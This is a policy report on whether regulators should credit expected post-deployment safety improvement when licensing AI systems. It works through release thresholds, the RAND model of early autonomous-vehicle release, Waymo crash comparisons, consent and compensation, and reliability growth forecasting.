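# Licensing AI systems whose safety is expected to improve through deployment

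## Release thresholds and what crediting improvement means

Some AI systems become safer after release because their developers see what goes wrong and correct it. A regulator deciding whether to permit such a system can judge it only as it stands, or can also count the improvement it expects in the system's favour. In this report, "improvement credit" means counting that expected improvement.

The decision arises only where a company needs permission before release, as with medicines, aircraft and many medical devices. *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report on advanced AI, calls this approval regulation, meaning that a firm may not market a product until a regulator has approved it based on tests of that product. The American version grew out of a disaster in 1937, when a drug company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance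 and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required evidence of safety before a new drug could be sold.

A deployment licence is official permission to put an AI system into use. It can carry conditions, and the regulator can withdraw it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a licence for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would have to show that they meet a set of safety standards to get the licence and keep it. Self-driving cars are closer to having such a licence. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle to drive itself, attach conditions, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation if, for instance, the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. The part of the Act that creates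 this scheme had not come into force by June 2026.

The release threshold is the level of safety that a developer must show before a system is released. Regulators usually set it relative to the risk from the people or products that the system would replace, and rarely at zero harm. For automated driving, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two such comparisons. A positive risk balance requires the system to present less risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares the new system with existing or earlier systems.

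Two regulations on automated vehicles, United Nations Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426, take human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). That doesn't settle which human driver to use as the standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, consulted on three candidates: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so it is easier to beat. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply the 2024 Act, proposes the careful and competent driver.

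Even with the baseline chosen, tests before release miss some of the risk, most clearly the risk of rare harms. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Nidhi Kalra wrote in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars running day and night would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Ten thousand could cover it in six weeks, but a fleet that size would already be a deployment.

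*Balancing Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection for Devices Subject to Premarket Approval* (2015), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that safety questions remain open when the agency approves a medical device because some harms are rare, some take years to develop, and some appear only among users and in settings that the trials left out. Evaluations of AI systems in general have the same difficulty. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

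### Three rules for the release decision

Suppose the threshold is a number L, the highest acceptable rate of serious harm per use. The system's rate of harm is r1 in its first year, r2 in its second, and so on. Its exposure, the number of uses in a year, is n1 in the first year, n2 in the second, and so on.

The first-day rule permits release only if r1 is no greater than L, and gives no credit for later improvement. The UK Act has this form. A vehicle passes if it "is capable" of travelling autonomously, safely and legally, and the Secretary of State must be of that opinion when granting the authorisation. A vehicle that later stops meeting the test can lose its authorisation. The Secretary of State cannot relax the test by amending an authorisation, because the amended version must be one that they could grant afresh.

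The averaging rule permits release if the harm expected over a chosen period of T years stays within what the threshold would allow over the same period:

n1·r1 + n2·r2 + … + nT·rT ≤ L·(n1 + n2 + … + nT)

In its pure form, improvement credit lets a system start above the limit if forecasts put it far enough below the limit later. Similarly, the safety engineer Koopman observes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that the United States lets 18-year-olds drive partly because they tend to mature, even though they are riskier than older drivers. Koopman does not think the same reasoning applies to a fleet. Young drivers are a small share of traffic and other motorists often compensate for their mistakes, whereas a fleet that drove like an 18-year-old could make up most of the cars in a city.

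The conditional rule permits release now but lets the regulator end the permission if the developer does not meet a requirement by a set date. That requirement may be to provide evidence or to improve the system, and the two are easy to confuse.

The FDA uses the evidence version for devices, as it does for drugs under accelerated approval. Under its *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019), the agency may accept greater uncertainty about the benefits and risks of a device for a serious condition with unmet needs, and may let the manufacturer collect some of the data after approval. The legal standard stays the same, so the probable benefits must still outweigh the probable risks on the day of approval. The agency can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer does not provide the data.

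Only a condition that requires improvement gives credit for it, because the regulator sets that condition knowing, or at least believing, that the system falls short today.

### A worked example

Suppose people use a system 10 million times a year and the limit is 1 serious harm per million uses, which allows 10 harms a year. The system starts at 2 per million, so the regulator expects 20 harms in the first year, and the first-day rule keeps it off the market.

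Under the averaging rule, with a period of four years, the answer depends on how fast the rate falls.

| Year | Harms the limit allows | Expected harms if the rate halves each year | Expected harms if the rate falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 10.2 |
| Total | 40 | 37.5 | 59 |

If the rate halves every year, the system narrowly passes. If it falls by 20% a year, the system exceeds the four-year limit by about 19 harms, and its annual rate is still above the annual limit in the fourth year. To find the break-even point, let q be the fraction of the rate that remains after each year. The four-year total is then 20·(1 + q + q² + q³), which equals the limit of 40 when q + q² + q³ = 1. So q is about 0.54, which means the rate must fall by about 46% a year.

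On the first day, a system that will halve its harm rate is indistinguishable from one that will cut it by 20%, with the same test results and the same number of people at risk. Credit for improvement therefore depends on the forecast, and early experience may not settle which forecast was right. In the second year, the regulator expects 10 harms if the rate halves and 16 if it falls by 20%, but actual counts scatter around those figures. If harms occur independently, a count of 13 is about equally likely in either case (7% against 8%).

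The length of the period matters almost as much. Even the halving system fails over three years, with 35 expected harms against 30 allowed, but the slowly improving system passes over nine years, with about 87 against 90. A developer whose system improves slowly therefore has a strong incentive to ask for a long period.

Growth in use also helps the applicant. Suppose use doubles each year while the rate of harm halves. The system now causes 20 harms every year, or 80 in all, which is more than twice the total under steady use. But the limit now allows 150, because most of the use occurs in the later, safer years. A rule based on rates can therefore be easiest to meet under the forecast with the most victims. Whether that is perverse depends on what the extra uses replaced, and therefore on the baseline.

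A more basic objection to averaging is that it lets later safety make up for earlier harm. In the halving case, the system causes 10 harms too many in the first year and offsets them by staying below the threshold in the third and fourth. Koopman treats safety thresholds as constraints, so a design that breaks one is unacceptable however well it does on the others. Fewer deaths among passengers, for example, would not excuse more deaths among pedestrians. Koopman's argument concerns groups of people, not years, but if it carries over, a good fourth year cannot excuse a bad first one, and the averaging rule replaces the threshold with a weaker one.

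The improvement version of the conditional rule limits the harm from a wrong forecast. A one-year licence, renewable only if the rate has dropped to 1 per million, exposes the public to about 10 harms above the allowance before the regulator can end it, compared with 19 under the averaging rule with the 20% path. The licence achieves this reduction only if the regulator can measure the rate in time and is willing to take the system off the market.

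### A safer system and better knowledge of it

People use "improvement" for two things that can happen independently: the system becoming safer, and its developer and regulator becoming more certain of how safe it already was.

Suppose a system causes 0.5 harms per million uses, and that rate never changes. Before release, the developer runs 1 million test uses and sees no harm, which supports only the claim that the rate is below about 3 per million, at 95% confidence. In its first year, the system serves 10 million uses and causes 5 harms. At the same confidence level, the combined record now supports the claim that the rate is below a figure just under 1 per million. If the limit is 1 per million, the developer can now show that the system meets it, which it couldn't do at release, even though the software hasn't changed.

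If the developer then finds the cause of half those harms and issues a correction that works, the true rate drops to 0.25. But the record of 11 million uses belongs to the old version, and the new one has hardly any record. The system is safer, but the regulator has less direct evidence about it than the week before. Koopman points out that every software update to a car can weaken the predictive value of past data. Some of the old evidence may carry over. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical work that infers safety after a change from safe operation before it, but the inference depends on assuming that the change was an improvement.

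Aviation relies heavily on knowledge gained while aircraft are in service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) contrasts the roughly one thousand flights that might precede certification with the more than 62 million that the Airbus A320 family had flown by then. No test programme could support a prediction over a whole fleet's lifetime, so the certification authority needs enough confidence for perhaps the first six months and a small number of aircraft. Six months without failure then support the next, larger step. This works even if the aircraft never becomes safer, provided it was safe from the start.

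The debate on self-driving cars also treats the two kinds of improvement separately. A study by Kalra and Groves, summarised in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, concerned how a car's safety changes after its introduction. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that this study took the car's safety at release as perfectly known and treated the later gains as uncertain. Their proposal instead treats safety at release as uncertain. The car's expected safety must already be acceptable at release, but because that estimate may be wrong, feedback from the road must reduce the error quickly.

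Expected gains in safety lower the expected number of harms, but expected gains in knowledge alone do not. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that a system's harm rate is 0.5 or 3.5 per million, an average of 2. A year of use will very probably show which rate is correct, since one would produce about 5 harms and the other about 35. But today's forecast for the second year is still 2 per million, because both rates are equally likely. Learning reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, by repairing the system or withdrawing it if the rate proves to be the higher one. A developer's promise that "we will know much more in a year" is therefore a reason to grant a short licence, but not to count the system as safer than it now appears.

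### Monitoring and limited trials

Post-market obligations, such as reporting incidents or finishing a study, apply to systems that have already met the release threshold. They exist to catch systems that met it by mistake or have since fallen below it, and do not give credit for expected improvement. The UK consultation deliberately keeps monitoring separate from such credit. Respondents had suggested continuous learning across a fleet as a mark of good automated driving, and officials considered a principle on sharing and acting on lessons from incidents. They left it out of the safety standard and suggested putting it in the conditions attached to an authorisation. A manufacturer would have to learn from incidents, but promising to do so would not make authorisation easier to obtain.

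Limited trials seem closer to crediting expected improvement, because they let people use a system before it has met the full threshold. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which opened to applicants in January 2026, the agency may choose not to enforce its authorisation requirements for certain digital devices while they serve patients in a particular government payment programme and their makers collect real-world data. The agency expects to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and it excludes devices with a potential for serious risk to patients. The threshold for general release stays the same, because makers must still seek ordinary authorisation eventually and get no exemption for devices they offer outside the programme. The pilot limits harm by capping exposure and severity, which protects patients whether or not the devices improve.

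### What the argument for credit assumes

Improvement credit proper means permitting general use of a system that falls short today, on the ground that it will do better later. The worked example made this look like simple arithmetic by taking several things for granted. Kalra's suggestion that cars "not quite there" might save more lives overall needs them too. Set out in order, they are:

1. Total harm over a period is the right measure, so that harms avoided in later years can make up for extra harms in the first, even when they fall on different people.
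2. Someone can forecast the improvement before release, accurately enough to tell a fall of 50% a year from one of 20%.
3. Field data, the records of how the system behaves in real use, reveal the harms that occur. Otherwise the developer does not know what to correct, and a falling count may mean only that fewer harms reach the record.
4. Early harm can be undone, or at least stops when the developer corrects the system, and does not spread or become entrenched in the meantime.
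5. Developers keep the promises they made at approval, and regulators act against those who do not, even after many people have come to depend on the product.

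## The argument that early release reduces total harm

The best-known case for early release is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. More than 37,000 people had died on American roads the year before. Kalra and Groves estimated how many more people would die if regulators kept self-driving cars off the market until the cars were nearly perfect. In some of their scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

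### How the RAND model works

The study compares three policies, which let consumers buy automated cars once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user of the model must supply:

- how fast driving would grow without automated cars
- how the safety of ordinary cars changes
- when automated cars arrive and how far they spread
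- how much extra travel they cause
- how safe they are at first and later
- whether owners can upgrade cars already on the road

From these the model calculates road deaths each year with and without automated cars. It does not predict any of the inputs.

The researchers ran 500 scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes their main result, which is that the 10% policy saved more lives than either stricter policy in nearly all conditions over the short term and in all conditions over the long term. The researchers didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so "all" refers only to the futures they chose to explore and doesn't show how likely early release is to be right.

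RAND illustrated the finding with two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, and they reach the 80% share in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

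A stripped-down version of the model shows where the difference comes from. Let D be the number of road deaths a year without automated cars, s the share of miles that automated cars drive, and a the fraction by which they are safer than people. If total driving stays the same, the number of lives saved in a year is

D · s · a

If D stays at 37,000 and s and a rise linearly between the dates above, early release saves about 777,000 lives and late release about 400,000. Both figures are lower than RAND's, whose scenarios include growing traffic, but their ratio is almost the same. Only 53,000 of the 777,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. The rest are saved later, because early release puts a large fleet of nearly perfect cars on the road long before late release does.

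### Release below the baseline

All three policies require a car to be safer than human drivers when it is released. The 10% policy therefore still judges a car by its safety at release, though it sets a low bar, and it does not count later improvement in a car that starts out less safe than human drivers.

A year earlier, in the RAND commentary on how safe is safe enough, Kalra had considered the further step of regulators allowing cars that were not quite as safe as human drivers. Passengers would gain time for other things, which might outweigh some extra crashes. Developers might also use the early deployment to improve their cars so quickly that more lives were saved overall.

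In the simplified model, releasing self-driving cars before they are as safe as human drivers appears to add very few deaths. Suppose the cars start out 10% more dangerous than human drivers but still become 90% safer by 2035. They cause about 28 extra deaths before they overtake human drivers in safety, because so few of them are on the road, and the total number of lives saved barely changes. The result is very different if the cars never improve.

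| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 (simplified model) |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, 10% safer at first, 90% safer by 2035 | 777,000 |
| Release in 2020, 10% more dangerous at first, 90% safer by 2035 | 771,000 |
| Release in 2040, 90% safer from the start | 400,000 |
| Release in 2020, 10% safer throughout | 89,000 |
| Release in 2020, 10% more dangerous throughout | −89,000 |

Cars released in 2020 that never improved would have to be 45% safer than human drivers to match the cars released in 2040. The argument therefore depends much more on how much the cars improve than on how safe they are at release. This makes it difficult for regulators, who can test safety at release but have to guess at the improvement.

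### What regulators know about safety at release

Even the starting level is hard to establish. Kalra and Groves treated it as a known number in their model, an assumption that Koopman and Wagner criticised. *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a blog post by a self-declared non-expert, raises the same doubt, arguing that someone credible has to be able to tell when automated cars become as safe as human drivers, and that other people have to listen. RAND's own summary acknowledges that there was no accepted method for measuring whether a car was safer than a human driver.

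Better methods now exist, but they still involve a lot of judgement, even for cars that have been on the road for years. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal government between 2021 and 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing events that were not crashes, or that happened off public roads or under manual driving, left 736. The researchers then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

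The researchers needed that last step because human drivers leave so many crashes unreported, including about a third of those that cause injury. Waymo, the robotaxi company, instead raises the human rate of injury crashes in its own comparisons to allow for the 32% it assumes go unreported.

Such choices change only the size of the advantage for a car that is far safer than human drivers, but they can determine whether a car that only just meets RAND's permissive policy counts as safer at all. A car with an injury crash rate 10% below the corrected human rate is 32% above the uncorrected one (0.9 divided by 0.68 is about 1.32). Deaths are less likely to go unreported, but they are so rare that detecting a 10% difference takes an enormous number of miles. Regulators would therefore struggle to tell whether a car meets a "10% safer" threshold before its release, and perhaps for years afterwards.

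### Whether fast improvement needs wide deployment

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves found that waiting could match early release only if self-driving cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment. They called this implausible because the software learns largely from driving in varied conditions. In 2017 developers had only small fleets with safety drivers, so experience accumulated slowly.

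RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND said that neither he nor the companies influenced the report, which was peer reviewed and funded by donations and RAND's own income. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so this family tie gives little reason to doubt it. The tie is more relevant to the judgement about what is plausible, because the researchers had no data in 2017 that could settle that question.

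Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its staff have since published several comparisons with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results. The IIHS study is the most independent of the group, but it still relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily and on crash reports that the companies write themselves.

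| Source of the comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo staff, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% fewer injury crashes, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% fewer bodily-injury claims, 88% fewer property-damage claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | about 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes, 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
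| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the RAND premise. Waymo had passed the 75% mark on injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles without a human driver. Its fleet was still small some months later. *Waymo safety hub miles crashes robotaxi transparency*, a news report using data to June 2024, gives about 300 vehicles each in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo's two main markets. RAND modeled deaths, not injuries, but the cars had come close to what Kalra and Groves called nearly perfect without anything like the consumer sales they had in mind.

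Waymo has grown quickly since then. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites city-by-city figures from Bloomberg that total at least 3,800 vehicles. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports a fleet of 4,000 in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. But this is still far from wide deployment. Earlier in 2026, Waymo announced that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, which is roughly one in every 15,000 miles driven in the United States.

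It is also unclear whether the extra miles have made the cars safer. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human benchmark at 7.1 million miles and 82% below it at 271 million. These figures could hide real improvement, because Waymo has moved into new cities and changed how it calculates the benchmark. The reduction in serious injuries grew from 92% to 95% between two updates in 2026, but that change rests on a handful of crashes. Still, the record does not show the steep gains from mass use that early release is supposed to produce.

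A defender of the RAND argument can reply that Google started the project in 2009, so reaching this level took about 14 years, which is the kind of delay Kalra and Groves warned about. Selling cars to thousands of early customers might have shortened it. Waymo needed real roads to learn on, but it apparently did not need permission to sell cars to the public before they were as safe as human drivers. It did most of its learning through years of testing with staff on board, and then with a few hundred closely watched vehicles.

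Waymo's record also may not generalize to other companies or cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Waymo may be the safest of them. Its advantage over human drivers also varies by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

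The comparisons exclude freeways, and Waymo's main cities get little snow, but RAND's model applied one safety figure to driving across the whole country. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) similarly criticizes advocates who cite the 1.25 million people killed on the world's roads each year as if the technology would work in all local conditions.

Crash rates per mile can also overstate a robotaxi's safety. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile that somebody wants to travel, 82% fewer injury crashes per mile becomes 64% fewer per passenger mile. That is still a large advantage, but a car that was only 10% safer per mile would cause 80% more crashes for the same amount of useful travel. The RAND model can account for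 this effect because it has an input for extra travel, but a release threshold expressed per mile cannot.

### Whether a bad crash halts the technology

Kalra did not think the projected number of lives saved settled the matter. In the 2017 RAND article, she warned that a backlash against a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt" and produce the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right policy probably lay between releasing cars when they were just better than average and waiting until they were nearly perfect. The full report also ended by favouring a middle ground, which people who quote its title tend to leave out.

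Suppose, in the simplified model, that a crash soon after release in 2020 would keep automated cars off the road until 2070. Early release is still better than waiting until 2040 unless the chance of such a crash exceeds 49%. Few people propose waiting 20 years, however. A five-year delay would lead to about 133,000 additional deaths, but if the extra testing would remove the danger of a shutdown, the delay is worthwhile whenever that danger exceeds 17%.

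Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that damaged public confidence and led to the closure of the programmes responsible. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Neither crash stopped the rest of the industry, and Waymo expanded after both. But they suggest that a company that releases a car too early may not last long enough to deliver the improvement it promised. If a regulator has counted on that improvement, the public will have borne the early risk without getting the promised benefit from that company.

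### Adding up harms across people and years

In the RAND calculation, a death avoided in 2065 offsets a death in 2025. Whether this is acceptable depends heavily on how safe the cars are when they are released.

If self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers for everybody, then releasing them lowers each person's risk from the first day, and no one takes on extra risk for the sake of people who benefit later. Some people will die in crashes that a human driver would have avoided, but nobody could have identified them in advance, and release had lowered their expected risk too.

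Releasing a system while it is below the safety baseline leaves some people worse off. In the earlier worked example, the limit was 1 harm per million uses, and the system started at 2 and halved its rate each year. Someone who uses it equally in all four years faces an average of 0.94 per million, just inside the limit, but someone who uses it only in the first year faces 2. Averaging over time is reasonably fair to people exposed throughout, because they get the later benefit themselves. It is harder to justify to people who die, move away or stop using the system before it improves, and over RAND's 50 years they would make up a large part of the population.

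The early risk would also be concentrated in particular places. According to figures relayed by Herger, just under a third of Waymo's vehicles operate around San Francisco. If those cars were more dangerous than human drivers, pedestrians there would face extra risk so that streets could be safer in cities that got the technology later.

The best reply is that delay also has victims. People killed by drunk or distracted drivers did not agree to bear that risk while engineers perfected an alternative. If early release makes cars much safer sooner, refusing it sacrifices later victims to spare earlier ones. This reply is strong, but it depends entirely on early release speeding up improvement, and the Waymo record gives little support for that. If early release does not speed up improvement, the early victims bear the extra risk for no one's benefit.

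Koopman's different objection applies even to cars that are safer than people overall. A human driver who runs a red light and injures someone is negligent, however good their past record. Koopman argues that a computer driver owes other road users the same duty of care, so a low average crash rate does not excuse negligent driving. Safety regulators already act somewhat like this. When a car model has a dangerous defect, they expect the manufacturer to recall it, without first asking whether the car is still safer than average. Waymo's overall record with pedestrians is very good, but the US National Transportation Safety Board still opened an investigation in 2026 after one of the company's vehicles struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

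Regulators can also check for the trade that Koopman rules out, in which passengers become safer while pedestrians face more risk, but only if they have separate figures for each group. That is a good reason for a licence to require them. Waymo reports that injury crashes are down by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so its passengers' safety does not seem to put vulnerable road users at greater risk.

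I don't think Koopman's objection rules out using totals. A regulator who ignored them could keep a car off the road because of a rare type of error while human drivers killed far more people. But the objection means that a good total is not enough, and that expected improvement cannot excuse a known defect that the developer could repair before release.

### Consent and compensation

Consent is one way to make early risk fairer. A passenger who orders a driverless taxi could reasonably accept more risk in return for an earlier or cheaper service, as long as the company is honest about the risk, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi has not chosen to take that risk.

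The EU's AI Act shows that the law can require formal consent for some tests of AI systems, though not all. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, allows developers to test certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, on people before putting them on the market. The authorities must approve the developer's plan, and a test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of another six. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent beforehand. The developer must tell them the purpose, conditions and length of the test, and they can refuse or leave at any time without penalty. Article 60 makes an exception for some law-enforcement tests that asking for consent would defeat, but these tests must not harm the people involved.

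Two features of these rules limit their use for systems like self-driving cars. The rules protect the "subject" of a test, defined as a person who participates in it, and a passer-by does not obviously participate. They also require that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, but a collision cannot be reversed the way an employer can reconsider a rejected job application. In any case, the Act leaves vehicle approval mostly to separate EU legislation.

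When individual consent is impossible, the nearest substitute is a public decision by an authority that answers to the people at risk. The decision is more legitimate if it covers a limited area and period and residents know what it allows. It still falls short of consent, because a majority can vote to expose a minority to the risk.

If early release produces the large net benefit that its supporters expect, developers should be able to afford generous compensation for the few people it harms. The Swiss Re comparison suggests they can, at least in Waymo's case, because bodily-injury claims were so rare. Article 60 leaves developers liable under ordinary law for damage they cause during a test. Britain has gone further for automated vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim directly,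 and the victim does not have to prove a defect in the software.

A developer that asks for credit for expected safety improvements but refuses to compensate early victims casts doubt on its own forecast. Even so, money cannot make up for a death, and compensation does not justify exposing people to a risk that the regulator would otherwise reject.

### The comparison with novice drivers

Novice drivers are the familiar case in which societies accept early risk for later improvement, partly because learners need practice on real roads.

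New drivers improve quickly. *Driving Experience, Crashes and Traffic Citations of Teenage Beginning Drivers* (McCartt, Shabanova and Leaf, 2003) found that 5.3% of new teenage drivers had their first crash in the first month after getting a licence, compared with an average of 2.5% a month over the next 11 months. In the previous section's worked example, breaking even required a fall of 46% in a year, and these drivers achieved slightly more than that almost at once.

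Most American states license new drivers in stages: they first drive with a supervising adult, then alone but with restrictions on driving at night or carrying other teenagers, and only later without restrictions. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) found that stronger programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds. One possible explanation is that some teenagers put off getting a licence until the restrictions no longer applied to them, and so reached 18 with less experience. If so, there is some truth in the argument for early release, because restrictions can prevent learning as well as immediate harm.

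The analogy with teenage drivers is still weaker than it looks. A teenager has to drive in traffic to become an experienced driver, whereas a developer can improve its system using simulations, test tracks and cars with a trained supervisor on board. Graduated licences also restrict new drivers while they are most dangerous, and the closest equivalent for automated cars is a small fleet in a limited area, not general sale. Koopman also pointed out that young drivers make up only a small share of traffic, whereas a successful fleet would make up a larger one.

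The biggest difference between beginner drivers and a new driving system is how well licensing authorities can predict their improvement. Authorities know roughly how quickly beginners improve because they have watched generations of them learn. They have no such history for a new driving system, and the nearest substitute is its own short record of failures and repairs.

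## Forecasting improvement with reliability growth models

Since the 1960s, engineers have used records of a system's failures and repairs to forecast its improvement, mostly for weapons and aircraft. Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as developers find failures and remove their causes. A regulator who wanted to give credit for expected improvement would probably start with these forecasting methods, which fit a curve to a short record of failures and extend it to predict future ones.

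The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study for the Department of Defense, describes the process behind these curves as "test, analyze, and fix". Developers run the system until it fails, trace the failure to its root cause and change the design. Then they test again to check that the change removed the failure and caused no new ones.

Each successful round raises reliability, and the early rounds tend to raise it most because testers usually encounter the most frequent failures first. A failure that occurs once every 50 hours will almost certainly appear in 1,000 hours of testing, but one that occurs once every 50,000 hours has a 2% chance of appearing.

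### Duane's observation and the power law

In 1964, the engineer J. T. Duane was studying development tests of aircraft accessories. When Duane plotted total failures against total test time, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly along a straight line. Statisticians later turned this observation into the power law model, which became the standard one for American defence systems. If T is the total time on test, the expected number of failures so far is

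N(T) = μT^β

and the failure rate at that moment is the slope of the curve:

λ(T) = μβT^(β−1)

The parameter μ sets the scale, and β determines how the failure rate changes as testing continues. The rate stays constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1. With β at 0.6, doubling the test time multiplies the total number of failures by about 1.5 instead of 2, and the failure rate falls by 24%.

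Under this model, improvement keeps slowing down. If β is 0.6, each further 24% cut in the failure rate takes as much testing as all the testing before it. Halving the failure rate requires multiplying the total test time by 5.7 if β is 0.6, and by 32 if β is 0.8.

This changes the earlier worked example, in which a system that caused 20 harms in its first year passed a four-year test if its rate halved every year. Suppose instead that the harms follow the power law with β at 0.6, use is steady, and the clock starts at release. The second year brings about 10 harms, as it would if the rate halved, but the third brings about 8 and the fourth about 7. The total is 46 harms against a limit of 40, so the system fails. A regulator with two years of data could easily mistake this curve for one that halves every year. Testing before release raises the forecast further, because the steepest part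 of the curve is over by the time the system is released.

### How much depends on β

Suppose a system fails 40 times in its first 1,000 hours and must reach a rate of 0.01 failures an hour. Under the power law, the current rate is β times the average rate so far, so if β is 0.6, the current rate is 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 failures an hour. The rate then falls in proportion to (T/1,000)^(−0.4), where T is the total hours of operation, and reaches 0.01 when T is 1,000 × 2.4^2.5, or about 8,900 hours. Other values of β give very different answers.

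| β | Failures per hour at 1,000 hours | Total hours needed to reach 0.01 | Further failures on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.024 | 8,900 | 109 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 30,900 | 402 |
| 0.8 | 0.032 | 335,000 | 4,150 |

The system has to go through the failures in the last column to learn from them. During development, those failures break the company's equipment and take up its time. After release, they also affect users and bystanders. If one failure in a hundred injures somebody, about one injury will occur on the way to the target when β is 0.6, and about 42 when it is 0.8.

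A large fleet accumulates the operating hours sooner but does not reduce the number of failures. A thousand machines running continuously could log 335,000 hours in two weeks, but engineers could hardly diagnose and correct 4,150 failures in that time. The fleet would keep failing at the old rate while they caught up.

The first 40 failures are not enough to show which row of the table applies. If they give a best estimate of 0.7 for β and follow the power law exactly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.93. The system reaches its target after 4,000 hours at the lower end of that interval and effectively never at the upper end.

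### Removing failure types one at a time

The power law treats improvement as continuous, even during a test in which nobody changes the design. The Department of Defense has more recently used another model that more closely matches what engineers do. It assumes the system has many types of failure, each with its own rate. When developers find and correct one type, the total failure rate drops in a step, while undiscovered types keep occurring at the same rates.

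The size of the step depends on fix effectiveness, the fraction of a failure type's rate that a correction removes. If a type causes 5 failures per 1,000 hours and fix effectiveness is 0.8, the correction reduces the rate to 1 failure per 1,000 hours. Developers leave some failure types uncorrected, often because fixing them would be too expensive or infeasible.

These two facts set a limit on how far the system can improve. Take the system that fails 40 times per 1,000 hours, and suppose its developer will never correct the types that cause 4 of those failures. If the developer eventually finds all the others and corrects them with effectiveness d, the number of failures left per 1,000 hours is

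4 + 36·(1 − d)

The target is 10 failures per 1,000 hours, so fix effectiveness, d, must be at least 0.83. If d is 0.80, failures level off at 11.2 per 1,000 hours, and further use will not bring them down to 10. A regulator relying on this model would therefore have to know whether d was 0.80 or 0.85.
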